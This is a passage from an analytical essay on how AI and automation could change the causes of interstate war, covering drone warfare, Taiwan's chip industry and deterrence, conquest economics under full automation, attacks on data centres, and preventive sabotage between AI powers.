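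Keeping soldiers out of danger can also put more civilians at risk. Erik Gartzke and Walsh studied American drone strikes in Pakistan and found that militants tended to respond with more terrorist attacks on civilians. Lindsay, citing their work, explains that militants cannot hurt an enemy who sends only machines, so they attack people they can reach. Cause and effect are hard to prove, because the United States may have struck more often when militants were becoming more active. An earlier study by Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found that militant violence fell in the areas that drones hit. Both results could be right if the militants moved their attacks elsewhere. The civilians killed in Pakistan were not American voters, so in Caverley's theory their deaths would do little to restrain an American government.

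### Lindsay's reply

Lindsay does not think anyone can predict whether automation will make war more or less likely overall, because it changes four things in the bargaining model at once: the balance of power, the costs of fighting, what each side demands, and how uncertain each side is about the other three.

If one side has better machines and both sides know it, the weaker side should make concessions, and war becomes less likely. Secret or untested machines make miscalculation more likely. A country that sends machines also reveals little about its willingness to suffer. Its opponent can't tell whether it chose machines because they work best or because it would give up after its first casualties, and an opponent who guesses wrong may fight on. AI can also add to what countries demand of each other, because they may start to quarrel over the chips, data and skilled people it depends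 on.

Lindsay is right that these effects don't add up to a general law, but some cases are clearer. A government that can strike a weak enemy with machines, and has little to fear from retaliation, does lose less by fighting, so the claim that automation encourages force is most convincing for small, one-sided operations. It is much less convincing for a war between two countries that both have drones. In Ukraine, each side's machines have increased the other's losses, which should widen the bargaining range, but the war has gone on.

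### Does military AI make people more important?

Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes human judgement more valuable in war. They reason that AI makes predictions cheaper, which increases the demand for data and for judgement about which outcomes matter and how much, just as cheaper coffee leads people to buy more milk. If a program estimates a 90 percent chance that a van is carrying soldiers, somebody still has to decide whether a 10 percent chance of killing a family is acceptable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation to work where the data are good and the goals are clear, as in some kinds of logistics, and to cause trouble in much of combat, where the enemy hides and the goals conflict.

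The war in Ukraine supports part of this. Jamming and deception spoil the data, and the Russian army's search for students and trained specialists suggests that drones have made some human skills more valuable. But AI in 2026 does much more than predict. It can write software, draft plans and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Severini reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude during its strikes on Iran. Lindsay's 2024 claim that AI cannot judge what is worth killing and dying for looks too strong today as a claim about ability, since a model can weigh the family against the soldiers and give reasons for its answer. Whether a government should let it decide is a separate question, and people may want to keep such decisions for themselves even if a machine would make them well.

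Even if human judgement stays important, very few people may be needed to supply it. An army that needs 700,000 soldiers has to find that many people who will go, and Russia spends trillions of rubles a year to do so. An army of machines might need only a few thousand engineers and officers, whose decisions would matter a great deal. Goldfarb and Lindsay would then be right about the importance of people, but nearly everyone outside that small group would have lost the chance to refuse to take part.

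## Taiwan's chip industry and the new dependence that AI creates

The machines that could replace workers and soldiers need computer chips, and most of the best chips come from Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. A government that no longer needs many of its own people may come to depend on a few factories abroad. AI would then change the source of economic interdependence without ending it. Whether this keeps the peace depends on what an attacker could gain from the factories and how much it would mind losing them.

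### What Taiwan makes and what it needs

Nvidia, Apple and AMD design chips but pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC's share of global contract chipmaking revenue rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Focus Taiwan reported that the share reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

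Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips differ because sources define "most advanced" differently. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, which do the computing in phones and data centres. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90 percent, which is plausible only for the newest generations.

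TSMC can't make these chips alone. Each goes through more than 500 stages over four to six months, according to Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics*. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese companies supply about half of the world's silicon wafers and most of the light-sensitive coatings. American companies dominate design software, and some raw materials come from China. Taiwan also imports almost all its fuel and usually has less than two weeks of natural gas in storage.

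Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that TSMC's foreign suppliers protect Taiwan more than TSMC itself does. If TSMC needed nothing from abroad, China could seize its plants and jump to the front of the industry. But the plants depend on these suppliers and would soon stop working after an invasion. In an academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), they compared international crises and found that trade through complex supply chains generally discouraged escalation. But countries that share such supply chains are often rich allies with other reasons not to fight, so it is hard to tell from this comparison how much the supply chains contributed.

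### Could an invader use the plants?

An invader would also need TSMC's engineers. Accounts don't list the value of what they know, but the experience of TSMC's competitors gives some idea of it. Samsung and Intel bought the same ASML machines but struggled for years to make as many working chips with them. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to process on these machines and has room for 60 large chips. If 48 of the chips work, each working chip costs about $420, compared with about $1,110 if only 18 work.

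Much of this knowledge is still in Taiwan. Haver Analytics reports that TSMC keeps its leading research and trial production there. The company sent experienced Taiwanese technicians to help set up its first plant in Arizona, and production still started about a year late. An occupier would have trouble forcing people to do this work well because, as Brooks argued, such work is hard to supervise. Even willing engineers could not keep the plants running for long without foreign parts and chemicals.

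The conquest argument is weaker against a slow takeover. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China disrupts traffic around Taiwan until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, then offers to buy 51 percent of the company and protect its shipping. The engineers would keep their employer and their pay, which is closer to what happened in Vichy France than in the Ruhr. Foreign suppliers could still refuse to deal with the new owner, and Bloomberg Economics thinks Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the industry.

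Taiwan could also threaten to destroy the plants itself. Yadav and Reason doubt that anyone would believe the threat, because Taiwan would have to wreck its most valuable industry after the threat had already failed to stop an invasion.

### Does the industry protect Taiwan?

People who call the industry a "silicon shield" may mean either that China would not risk losing the chips or that the United States would fight to save them. Bloomberg Economics has estimated how much output a crisis would destroy in its first year.

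| | War between China and the US, % of GDP lost | Blockade of Taiwan, % of GDP lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 40 | 12.5 |
| China | 11 | 8.9 |
| United States | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| World | 9.6 | 5.3 |

A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its GDP and Japan 14.7 percent. The model assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in line with the chip supply, that the fighting stays in the region without nuclear weapons, and that either crisis lasts a year. The 40 percent figure for Taiwan is also an assumption, taken from other modern wars. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15 percent of its GDP.

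The war estimates also include sanctions, blocked shipping and falling share prices, so they are a poor measure of the damage from losing the chips. The blockade estimates are a better guide because most of the damage in them comes from the missing chips. By these figures, going from a blockade to a war would cost China only another two percent of GDP, although China would also risk its fleet and a nuclear exchange. Edward Grey made a similar point about Britain's trade in 1914. The prospect of losing the chips may therefore do more to discourage China from starting a crisis than from escalating one.

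Chinese leaders might also accept the loss. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* suggested that so high a price gives every side a strong incentive to avoid war. But according to the 2026 report, Beijing might still attack if it believed Taiwan was about to separate for good. The Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification, a goal much older than the chip industry. Governments also recently risked a large economic shock in the Iran war, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off essential supplies of oil, gas and fertiliser. According to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), a crisis over Taiwan would be much worse. It should therefore be a stronger deterrent, but the difference is one of degree.

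American protection of Taiwan depends less on chips than the phrase "silicon shield" suggests, because the commitment is decades older than the island's chip industry. The Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth for this reason, though it dates American opposition to a Communist takeover to 1945, which is too early. In January 1950 President Truman said American forces would not defend the island, and he changed his mind when the Korean War began that June.

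Customers can also find other suppliers. In 1861 the American South supplied more than three-quarters of Britain's cotton and expected Britain to intervene in the Civil War to secure the supply. Britain used up its stocks, bought more from India and Egypt, and stayed neutral. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) describes the same danger for Taiwan, whose importance is driving other countries to rely on it less.

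If the United States does come to care more about Taiwan because of chips, the risk of war could rise or fall. China might be less willing to attack, but Lindsay notes that TSMC may raise the stakes of the conflict, and Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that it could drag the United States into a war with a nuclear power. In the bargaining model, the risk depends on the cost of war relative to the stakes. If the dispute is worth 100 and war would cost the two sides 35 between them, the bargaining range covers 35 percent of the stakes. If chips raise the stakes to 200 but the costs only to 50, the range covers only 25 percent.

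Pham and Scholten would reply that China cannot gain Taiwan's chip production by conquest, so the chips do not make conquest more valuable. But a country that could not run the plants might still benefit from their destruction if its rival needed them more. It would have a stronger motive to destroy them if the rival had already stopped it from buying the chips.

### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

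In 1940, three years into its war in China, Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile followed. Roosevelt may have meant to let some oil through, but his officials released no money to pay for it, so the freeze became an embargo. Japan had enough oil left for roughly two years, or less if it fought a major war.

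Waiting would have weakened Japan, because its fuel was running down and the United States was building a much larger fleet. Japan's navy calculated that it had about 70 percent of American naval strength in late 1941 and would have about 30 percent by 1944. On 6 September Japanese leaders agreed to decide on war if talks had made no progress by early October. The Americans wanted Japan to leave China, but Japan refused. On 7 December it attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while Japan conquered South-East Asia. One of its main targets was the Dutch East Indies, which produced more oil than Japan normally used.

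In an invented example, the dispute is worth 100, and Japan has a 0.4 chance of winning a war with full fuel tanks but only 0.1 once they are empty. War would do 10 worth of damage to Japan and 5 to the United States. Fighting at once is then worth 40 − 10 = 30 to Japan. After the oil runs out, the United States would concede at most 10 + 5 = 15, so Japan does better by attacking now.

Moltke worried about the same problem of shifting power in 1914, except that here the United States had caused part of the shift and could have reversed it by selling oil. Japan's own expansion had provoked the embargo, so the embargo was not the only cause of the war. But this case fits Copeland's theory about trade expectations better than 1914 does, because oil was central to the decision to fight.

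Japan captured the oilfields in early 1942 and soon had many of them working. American submarines then sank the tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil reached Japan.

A chip embargo puts less pressure on China than the oil embargo put on Japan, because chips, unlike fuel, can be used for years, and China makes many of its own. Another difference is that Japan could use the oilfields it captured. But the fear of falling behind could recur. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would soon give the United States a decisive military advantage, they might conclude, as Japan's admirals did, that waiting would only weaken their position. Destroying TSMC's plants would then be a way to slow the Americans down, even if China gained no chips.

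### How the dependence is changing

TSMC's first Arizona plant is increasing production and contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second was due to start receiving equipment in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. In July 2026 the company promised another $100 billion for at least four more plants, which brought its American commitment to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). When work on the fifth phase began on 4 December, President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that it was still $265 billion (Reuters, 2026, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*).

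Even so, production is slowly shifting away from Taiwan. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites an industry forecast that Taiwan's share of a broad group of advanced chips would fall from 68 to 60 percent by 2027, and the American share would rise from 12 to 17 percent.

Writers disagree about whether moving chip production abroad makes Taiwan safer. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that factories in America tie the two economies together and give Washington more reason to prevent a disruption. That is true while the American plants depend on research and parts from Taiwan, but plants that can run without Taiwan give Washington less reason to protect it. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would put 1.9 million German-brand cars at risk in 2026 but only about a million in 2030,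 because the United States and Europe will be making more advanced chips. Moving production limits the damage a war would do, which also gives other countries less reason to prevent one.

American export controls reduce China's stake in Taiwan's chip plants. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has sometimes loosened the limits. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Chinese companies got around the controls by renting computing power in data centres abroad, and the United States has since moved to restrict that too.

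China has responded by making more of its own chips. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, gets fine patterns out of older machines by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. In June 2025 an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei had also reportedly obtained a large number of chips from TSMC through an intermediary, so part of its supply still came from Taiwan. Chinese output has grown since, but in late 2026 China still had far less computing capacity for AI than the United States. As its own chips improve, China would lose less if TSMC's plants stopped, but it would also have less reason to want them.

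The United States is organising its partners through the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which commits signatories to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI. Seven countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Asia Times reported that Taiwan attended the first summit only as a guest and that the Netherlands took part without signing.

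So far the grouping is mostly a statement of intent. If it works, its members will depend more on each other and less on China, which supplies most of the world's refined rare earth metals. Martin and colleagues' findings suggest this would make war among the members less likely and war with China somewhat more likely.

### If the plants ran themselves

Chip plants already employ few people for their size. TSMC's Arizona site should support just over 21,000 permanent jobs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). That is about $12.6 million of investment per job. Overhead robots carry wafers between machines, while engineers and technicians tune processes and repair the equipment.

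If AI took over the engineers' work too, an invader would no longer need their cooperation, and Taiwan would lose the protection that the conquest argument describes. The know-how would be in software and data, which Taiwan could delete or lock before an invader arrived. But a spy could also copy the software and data without an invasion, while the experience of thousands of engineers is hard to copy.

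Automated chip plants in Taiwan would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, imported gas and minerals from several countries. People make most of these supplies today, but the supplies protect Taiwan because they come from places that an army occupying the island wouldn't control. This protection would remain even if ASML, which makes the Dutch machines, automated its factories too. It would end if one country could make everything itself, and AI might help China do that. China would then no longer need Taiwan's chips, but it would still want the island.

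Perhaps a few hundred thousand people worldwide do the work that matters most to the chip industry, counting those at its main suppliers. Their skills give their governments some influence over other governments, but give very little influence to Taiwanese bus drivers or Chinese textile workers, whose governments could need them less each year while needing chips more.

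## War between states under full automation

A government that could run its economy and army with machines would worry less about strikes and a shortage of recruits when deciding whether to start a war. No such economy exists, so most writing on the subject consists of scenarios. Three of these either end in war or remove a reason for peace, and each relies on a different part of the argument about labour.

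### Robots, plunder and one country far ahead

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could kill all or nearly all people, without claiming that any is inevitable. In the scenario about states, robots take over mining, manufacturing, farming and defence, so countries need less from abroad. Cheap solar power shrinks the trade in fuel, and some governments give up trade that would still be profitable because they care more about sovereignty. Each country comes to see the others as expendable and assumes they see it the same way. Countries arm, and their neighbours arm in response. Governments then program drone fleets to strike back automatically when someone crosses a red line, and a small violation sets off a chain of counterattacks that becomes a world war.

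The scenario's first step assumes too much, because states trade for more than labour. Robots can't make up for a shortage of lithium, and chipmakers buy Dutch lithography machines for their technology, not to save on wages. The scenario also depends on a dispute between the states. Latvia and Botswana could easily do without each other today, and neither is arming against the other. Most of the deaths in the scenario result from automatic retaliation, which has nothing to do with labour, since two close trading partners could also program their drones to retaliate.

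In another scenario, full automation gives states more to gain from conquest. Most of a rich country's wealth today lies in what its people can do. *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk, attributes this to the scarcity of labour in the industrial age, when machines and technology accumulated faster than the number of workers grew, making workers more valuable. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects AI to reduce the role of labour and make other inputs to production more important. If an AI system can do any job for the price of its hardware and electricity, employers won't pay a person much more than that. Most income then goes to whoever owns the land, minerals, power stations and machines. An army can seize all of these, and the conqueror can run them with copies of its own AI, so robbing a weak neighbour might be more profitable than trading with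 it.

The third scenario starts with one country far ahead of the rest. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong labelled "fairly speculative", argues that countries keep to common rules because they all gain from trade. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can, made one country overwhelmingly more productive, the others would have less to offer it, and it would have less reason to keep to the rules. It might stop behaving like a maritime power, which lives by trade, and start behaving like a continental one, which tries to be self-sufficient.

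This argument is more about indifference than aggression. It assumes that only the leading country can ignore the others, and only while its lead lasts, whereas in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario all the countries can ignore one another because they all have robots.

### A conquest in numbers

Suppose a territory produces 100 a year, of which 60 comes from people's work and 40 from land and equipment. A conqueror today could take all of the 40 but perhaps only a quarter of the 60, for a total of 55, because workers need something to live on and some leave or work badly. If machines did the same work and cost 10 a year to power and repair, the conqueror could take 90.

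Now suppose the war destroys 20 percent of what the conqueror could have taken. Occupation costs 20 a year, and retaliation by other countries, including embargoes, costs another 30. The conqueror would lose 6 a year today (0.8 × 55 − 50) and gain 22 a year after automation (0.8 × 90 − 50).

| Assumptions | Destroyed | Occupation | Retaliation | Net gain today | Net gain when automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
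| Starting case | 20% | 20 | 30 | −6 | 22 |
| More destruction | 50% | 20 | 30 | −22.5 | −5 |
| Costlier occupation | 20% | 40 | 30 | −26 | 2 |
| No retaliation | 20% | 20 | 0 | 24 | 52 |
| Heavy retaliation | 20% | 20 | 60 | −36 | −8 |

Automation makes conquest more attractive in every row, but whether conquest pays depends mostly on retaliation. In the starting case it pays today if retaliation costs less than 24 a year, and after automation if retaliation costs less than 52. Destruction can't cost the conqueror more than the 90 there is to take, and a conqueror can stop paying for an occupation by leaving. Retaliation has no such limit, as Iraq found in Kuwait. (The table leaves out the cost of winning the war, which would lower every figure in the last two columns.)

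The starting case assumes a fairly successful occupier. Today's conqueror gets 44 of the 80 that the war leaves, or 55 percent, which is about the share Germany took from France in 1943. Automation would add more for a conqueror who is worse at getting people to work. One who got nothing from the workers would receive only 32 today, so automation would add 40 a year instead of 28.

The 90 also excludes any cost of supporting the inhabitants. Today they live on the earnings the conqueror leaves them. If nobody needed their work, someone would have to support them, and if this cost the conqueror 25 a year, the gain of 22 would become a loss of 3. The conqueror could avoid that expense by driving them out or letting them starve. Full automation would thus remove a selfish reason for keeping a conquered population alive, even where it did not make conquest more likely.

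A bigger problem is that the 90 includes what the machines earn, and a country that can build machines cheaply could put them to work at home. If it has enough spare land, ore and energy for the same machines to earn the same 50 there, the territory adds only the original 40. Conquest would then lose 18 a year, which is worse than today. The plunder scenario works only if land, minerals or energy are so scarce that extra machines would earn little at home. Such scarcity could eventually arise in an economy that kept growing, but it doesn't follow from cheap machine labour alone.

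Even when conquest would be profitable, war need not follow. A weak country that expects to lose could hand over mining rights or a port. Both sides would be better off than if they fought, though the weak country might have to accept very bad terms. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, worries that a dominant power might want a country's land, a military base or a resource, and that the country could do very little about it without economic leverage.

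### Would there still be anything to trade?

Economists' standard argument, known as comparative advantage, is that a country that is better at producing everything can still gain from trade, whether people or machines do the work. Suppose an hour of machine time produces either 10 robots or 10 tonnes of copper in country A, and either 1 robot or 4 tonnes of copper in country B. A is better at both. But if they trade one robot for two tonnes of copper, B can get two robots for an hour of mining, instead of the one it could make itself, and A can get 20 tonnes of copper for an hour of robot-making, instead of the 10 it could mine itself.

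The reply is correct, but the gains may still be too small to matter to A. If B has 100 hours of machine time in total, it can mine 400 tonnes of copper and sell them for 200 robots, which A makes in 20 hours. A would have needed 40 hours to mine the copper itself, so trade saves it 20. If A has 100,000 hours, that is 0.02 percent of its total, and its government would hardly notice losing it. Without trade, B would lose half of what it could have had. The productivity lead in the LessWrong post therefore wouldn't end trade, but it could make trade far more important to one side than to the other.

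There is a similar debate about whether human workers will still have a place beside AI. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people and AI are imperfect substitutes, so people can specialise and trade with it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* replies that the theory explains who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objects that the arithmetic assumes both parties continue to exist, when taking someone's land can be more profitable than trading with them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor was invented, but farmers stopped feeding most of them. The theory has the same gap when applied to countries. The copper example assumes that B keeps its mines, but nothing in the arithmetic prevents A from seizing them.

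Trade could nevertheless stay large for a long time because countries have different things. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that trade after AGI will bring very large gains. A country that leads in AI would have abundant machine thinking but only a small part of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers. For example, American AI systems might tell German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. No country can make advanced chips alone, so a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level.

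Forethought doesn't think this would necessarily stop a determined leader. A country with more than half of world output could survive the temporary loss, or reduce its dependence gradually so that its output never fell. If its economy were doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss. The threefold drop is an illustration, not an estimate, but the reasoning is sound as long as growth is that fast.

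A country's exports would also affect its safety. Automation would put more countries in the position of a copper exporter, whose product, unlike the skill of Taiwan's engineers, is as useful to a country that seizes it as to one that buys it. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that countries such as Japan and the Netherlands should use their chipmaking equipment as leverage while the United States still needs it, even by credibly threatening to sell to China instead. That would work only until the United States or China learned to make the equipment itself.

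### Data centres are easy to break

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did more damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates region went offline. It cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. The attack disrupted banking and payments (Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*), and Amazon expected a "prolonged"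 recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)).

An automated economy would depend on buildings like these, and on the power lines and chip plants that keep them running. An invader would have to capture them intact, but the defenders could wreck or lock them first. In the conquest calculation, a gain of 22 would become a loss of 18 if the conqueror got no use from the captured machines. Machines that their owners can disable remotely would therefore give a country some of the protection it now gets from its skilled workers.

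This protection has gaps. Nobody can lock a lithium deposit, and if robots can build robots, a conqueror could replace wrecked machines much faster than anyone could train new engineers. A state's threat to destroy its own economy is also hard to believe, as is the threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants.

Vulnerable data centres could make war more likely by giving an advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose two equal countries dispute something worth 100, and whichever strikes first disables much of the other's computing and wins with probability 0.7. If each side suffers war damage worth 15, striking first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55. No division of 100 can give both sides 55, so under any settlement at least one side would prefer a surprise attack. If the damage to each side were 25, striking first would be worth only 45, and both would prefer an equal split. Vulnerable data centres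 increase both the damage from war and the advantage of striking first, so their net effect depends on whether the victim could still retaliate. Spare data centres elsewhere would help prevent war by reducing what a first strike could achieve.

### Fast growth and the cost of a lost year

AI could also make war costlier by increasing the economic growth that countries would lose by fighting. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a future in which economies grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. That forecast rests largely on the idea that AI will eventually be able to automate any task, and most economists do not expect growth anywhere near that fast. If it did happen, a country that lost a year of 25 percent growth to a war would end up 20 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been, compared with about 3 percent poorer for a country that lost a year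 of 3 percent growth.

High returns on investment at home strengthen the trade-off between investing and going to war. If investment at home returned 25 percent, $10 billion would earn $2.5 billion a year, so spending it to conquer a province that yielded $400 million a year would be a much worse use of the money. But the province's income might also grow quickly if the conqueror filled it with machines. And if growth at home had slowed because the country was running out of sites, minerals or power, taking them from a neighbour would be an investment in growth.

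Growth discourages war less when a government cares about its position relative to a rival. A war that delayed both countries' growth by a year would leave their relative size unchanged. Sabotage that delayed only the rival's growth by a year would leave its economy 20 percent smaller than it would have been, and the attacker would gain more from the delay if both economies were growing faster. Fast growth is a good reason not to start a long war for territory, but it could make a short attack on a rival's computers more tempting.

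### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed state can deter an invader even if its territory is worth taking. If the conqueror's economy produces 10,000 a year and the territory would yield 90 a year, even a 1 percent chance of permanently losing all of its own output amounts to an expected loss of 100 a year. That exceeds the gain even before other costs. The expected loss would outweigh any realistic gain, so automation would not make it profitable to conquer France or Pakistan.

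Nine states have nuclear weapons and around 180 do not. Some of those without them have a nuclear-armed ally, but that ally's promise to defend them depends on its willingness to risk its own cities. If a fully automated United States no longer needed Japanese machinery or South Korean chips, the Japanese and South Korean governments might reasonably question its promise. Losing that trade need not end the promise, though, because it has never depended on trade alone. The United States was already protecting both countries when they were poor.

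Technology could also weaken deterrence directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the possibility that AI could find submarines or track mobile missile launchers, and that missile defences could become good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. A state with all of these might believe it could attack a nuclear power safely. It would have to be almost certain, though, because a single submarine it failed to find could destroy several cities. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. For now, a nuclear deterrent is the best answer to the plunder scenario for the countries that have one.

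### Fear of a rival's sudden lead

A state might also attack because it fears what a rival's AI will soon be able to do. Unlike the routes to war above, this one doesn't require any change in the value of labour. If China believed that an American system was about to find all its submarines, it would have a reason to act at once, even if every Chinese and American worker still had a job. The same problem of shifting power worried Moltke in 1914 and Japan's admirals in 1941.

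An economic version of this fear does depend on automation. Today countries at the same level of development tend to grow at similar rates, so their relative sizes stay roughly constant. If machines did all the work, a country could use its output to build more workers, and growth might speed up as the economy got larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a simple model of accelerating growth to illustrate how one group could dominate economically. Forethought uses the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets the pace. The table applies it to two countries that don't trade or copy each other's technology, with starting outputs of 60 and 40 and *k* set at 1/6,000.

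| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The value of *k* is arbitrary, and changing it would shorten or lengthen the timetable. The formula also makes the larger economy infinite in year 100, so it can describe only a limited period. But it shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming without conquest. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* mentions the possibility of the United States producing 99 percent of world output.

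Trade and copying both make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If one country has 25 percent of world output and the others trade among themselves, the others form the larger economy and grow faster. Followers can also copy what the leader invents, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objects that spies and engineers work at human speed. If the leader were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, a product that took a follower the usual year to copy would be long out of date by then. The objection is fair if the followers have no comparable AI, but AI could help them copy faster too.

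*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines when such leads last. It models two rival economies and the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions fall into two groups. In one, copying and the slow pace of investment let the follower catch up. In the other, better AI leads to wider use, which brings in data and money for still better AI, and a modest lead becomes permanent. This can happen even if AI cannot improve itself. The model assumes that AGI replaces human labour perfectly and always works reliably, which makes the gap more likely to widen quickly.

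Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more from intervening while the gap is small. These interventions are economic, but a government considering sabotage would face the same pressure to act early. It would have to act before anyone could tell which of the two groups the real world belonged to, so it might attack to prevent a dominance that was never going to happen. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that the leader's advantage can only grow once the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI, which adds to the pressure to act early.

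Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If either superpower bid for dominance, the other would disrupt the attempt, perhaps with a cyberattack on its rival's training runs or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. Both know this, which should deter them from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the AI powers' situation. To keep it stable they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke which response, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

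The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a decisive weapon or an office assistant. Sabotage would also be based on a guess, before any attack had happened, and the victim might respond with force. But governments have lived with similar fears before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both rivals acquired nuclear weapons without a great-power war.

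A preventive attack seems the most urgent of the possible routes to a war between major powers. It requires only two governments that distrust each other and a belief, even a mistaken one, that time is running out, whereas the plunder scenario requires machines that can do nearly everything and a shortage of land or minerals.

### How far automation has gone

AI has advanced furthest in office work and other computer work, and as of late 2026 it has also begun to do original research, especially in mathematics. But about half of the world's income still goes to people for their work, so employers evidently still need them.

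Automation of physical work is much further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024, or roughly one for every 800 workers in the world. Most of them repeat a fixed set of movements, such as welding the same joint on every car. In a separate scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, about an unintended disaster, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and overtake people in nearly all remaining work around 2030. These are dates in a story rather than forecasts, and they look early for farms, mines and building sites.

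Forecasts of full automation are not very consistent. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the middle estimate for when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the middle estimate was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap mostly shows how unsure the researchers were. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so I would put little weight on the later date.

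Partial automation could still affect trade, starting with countries that sell cheap labour. Bangladesh gets more than four-fifths of its export income from clothing, which employs around four million people there. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that nearly every country that grew rich after Britain started with textiles, and that this route depends on cheap labour being useful to rich customers. Nobody buys socks because of who made them, so once robots can make them more cheaply, the whole market will go to robots.

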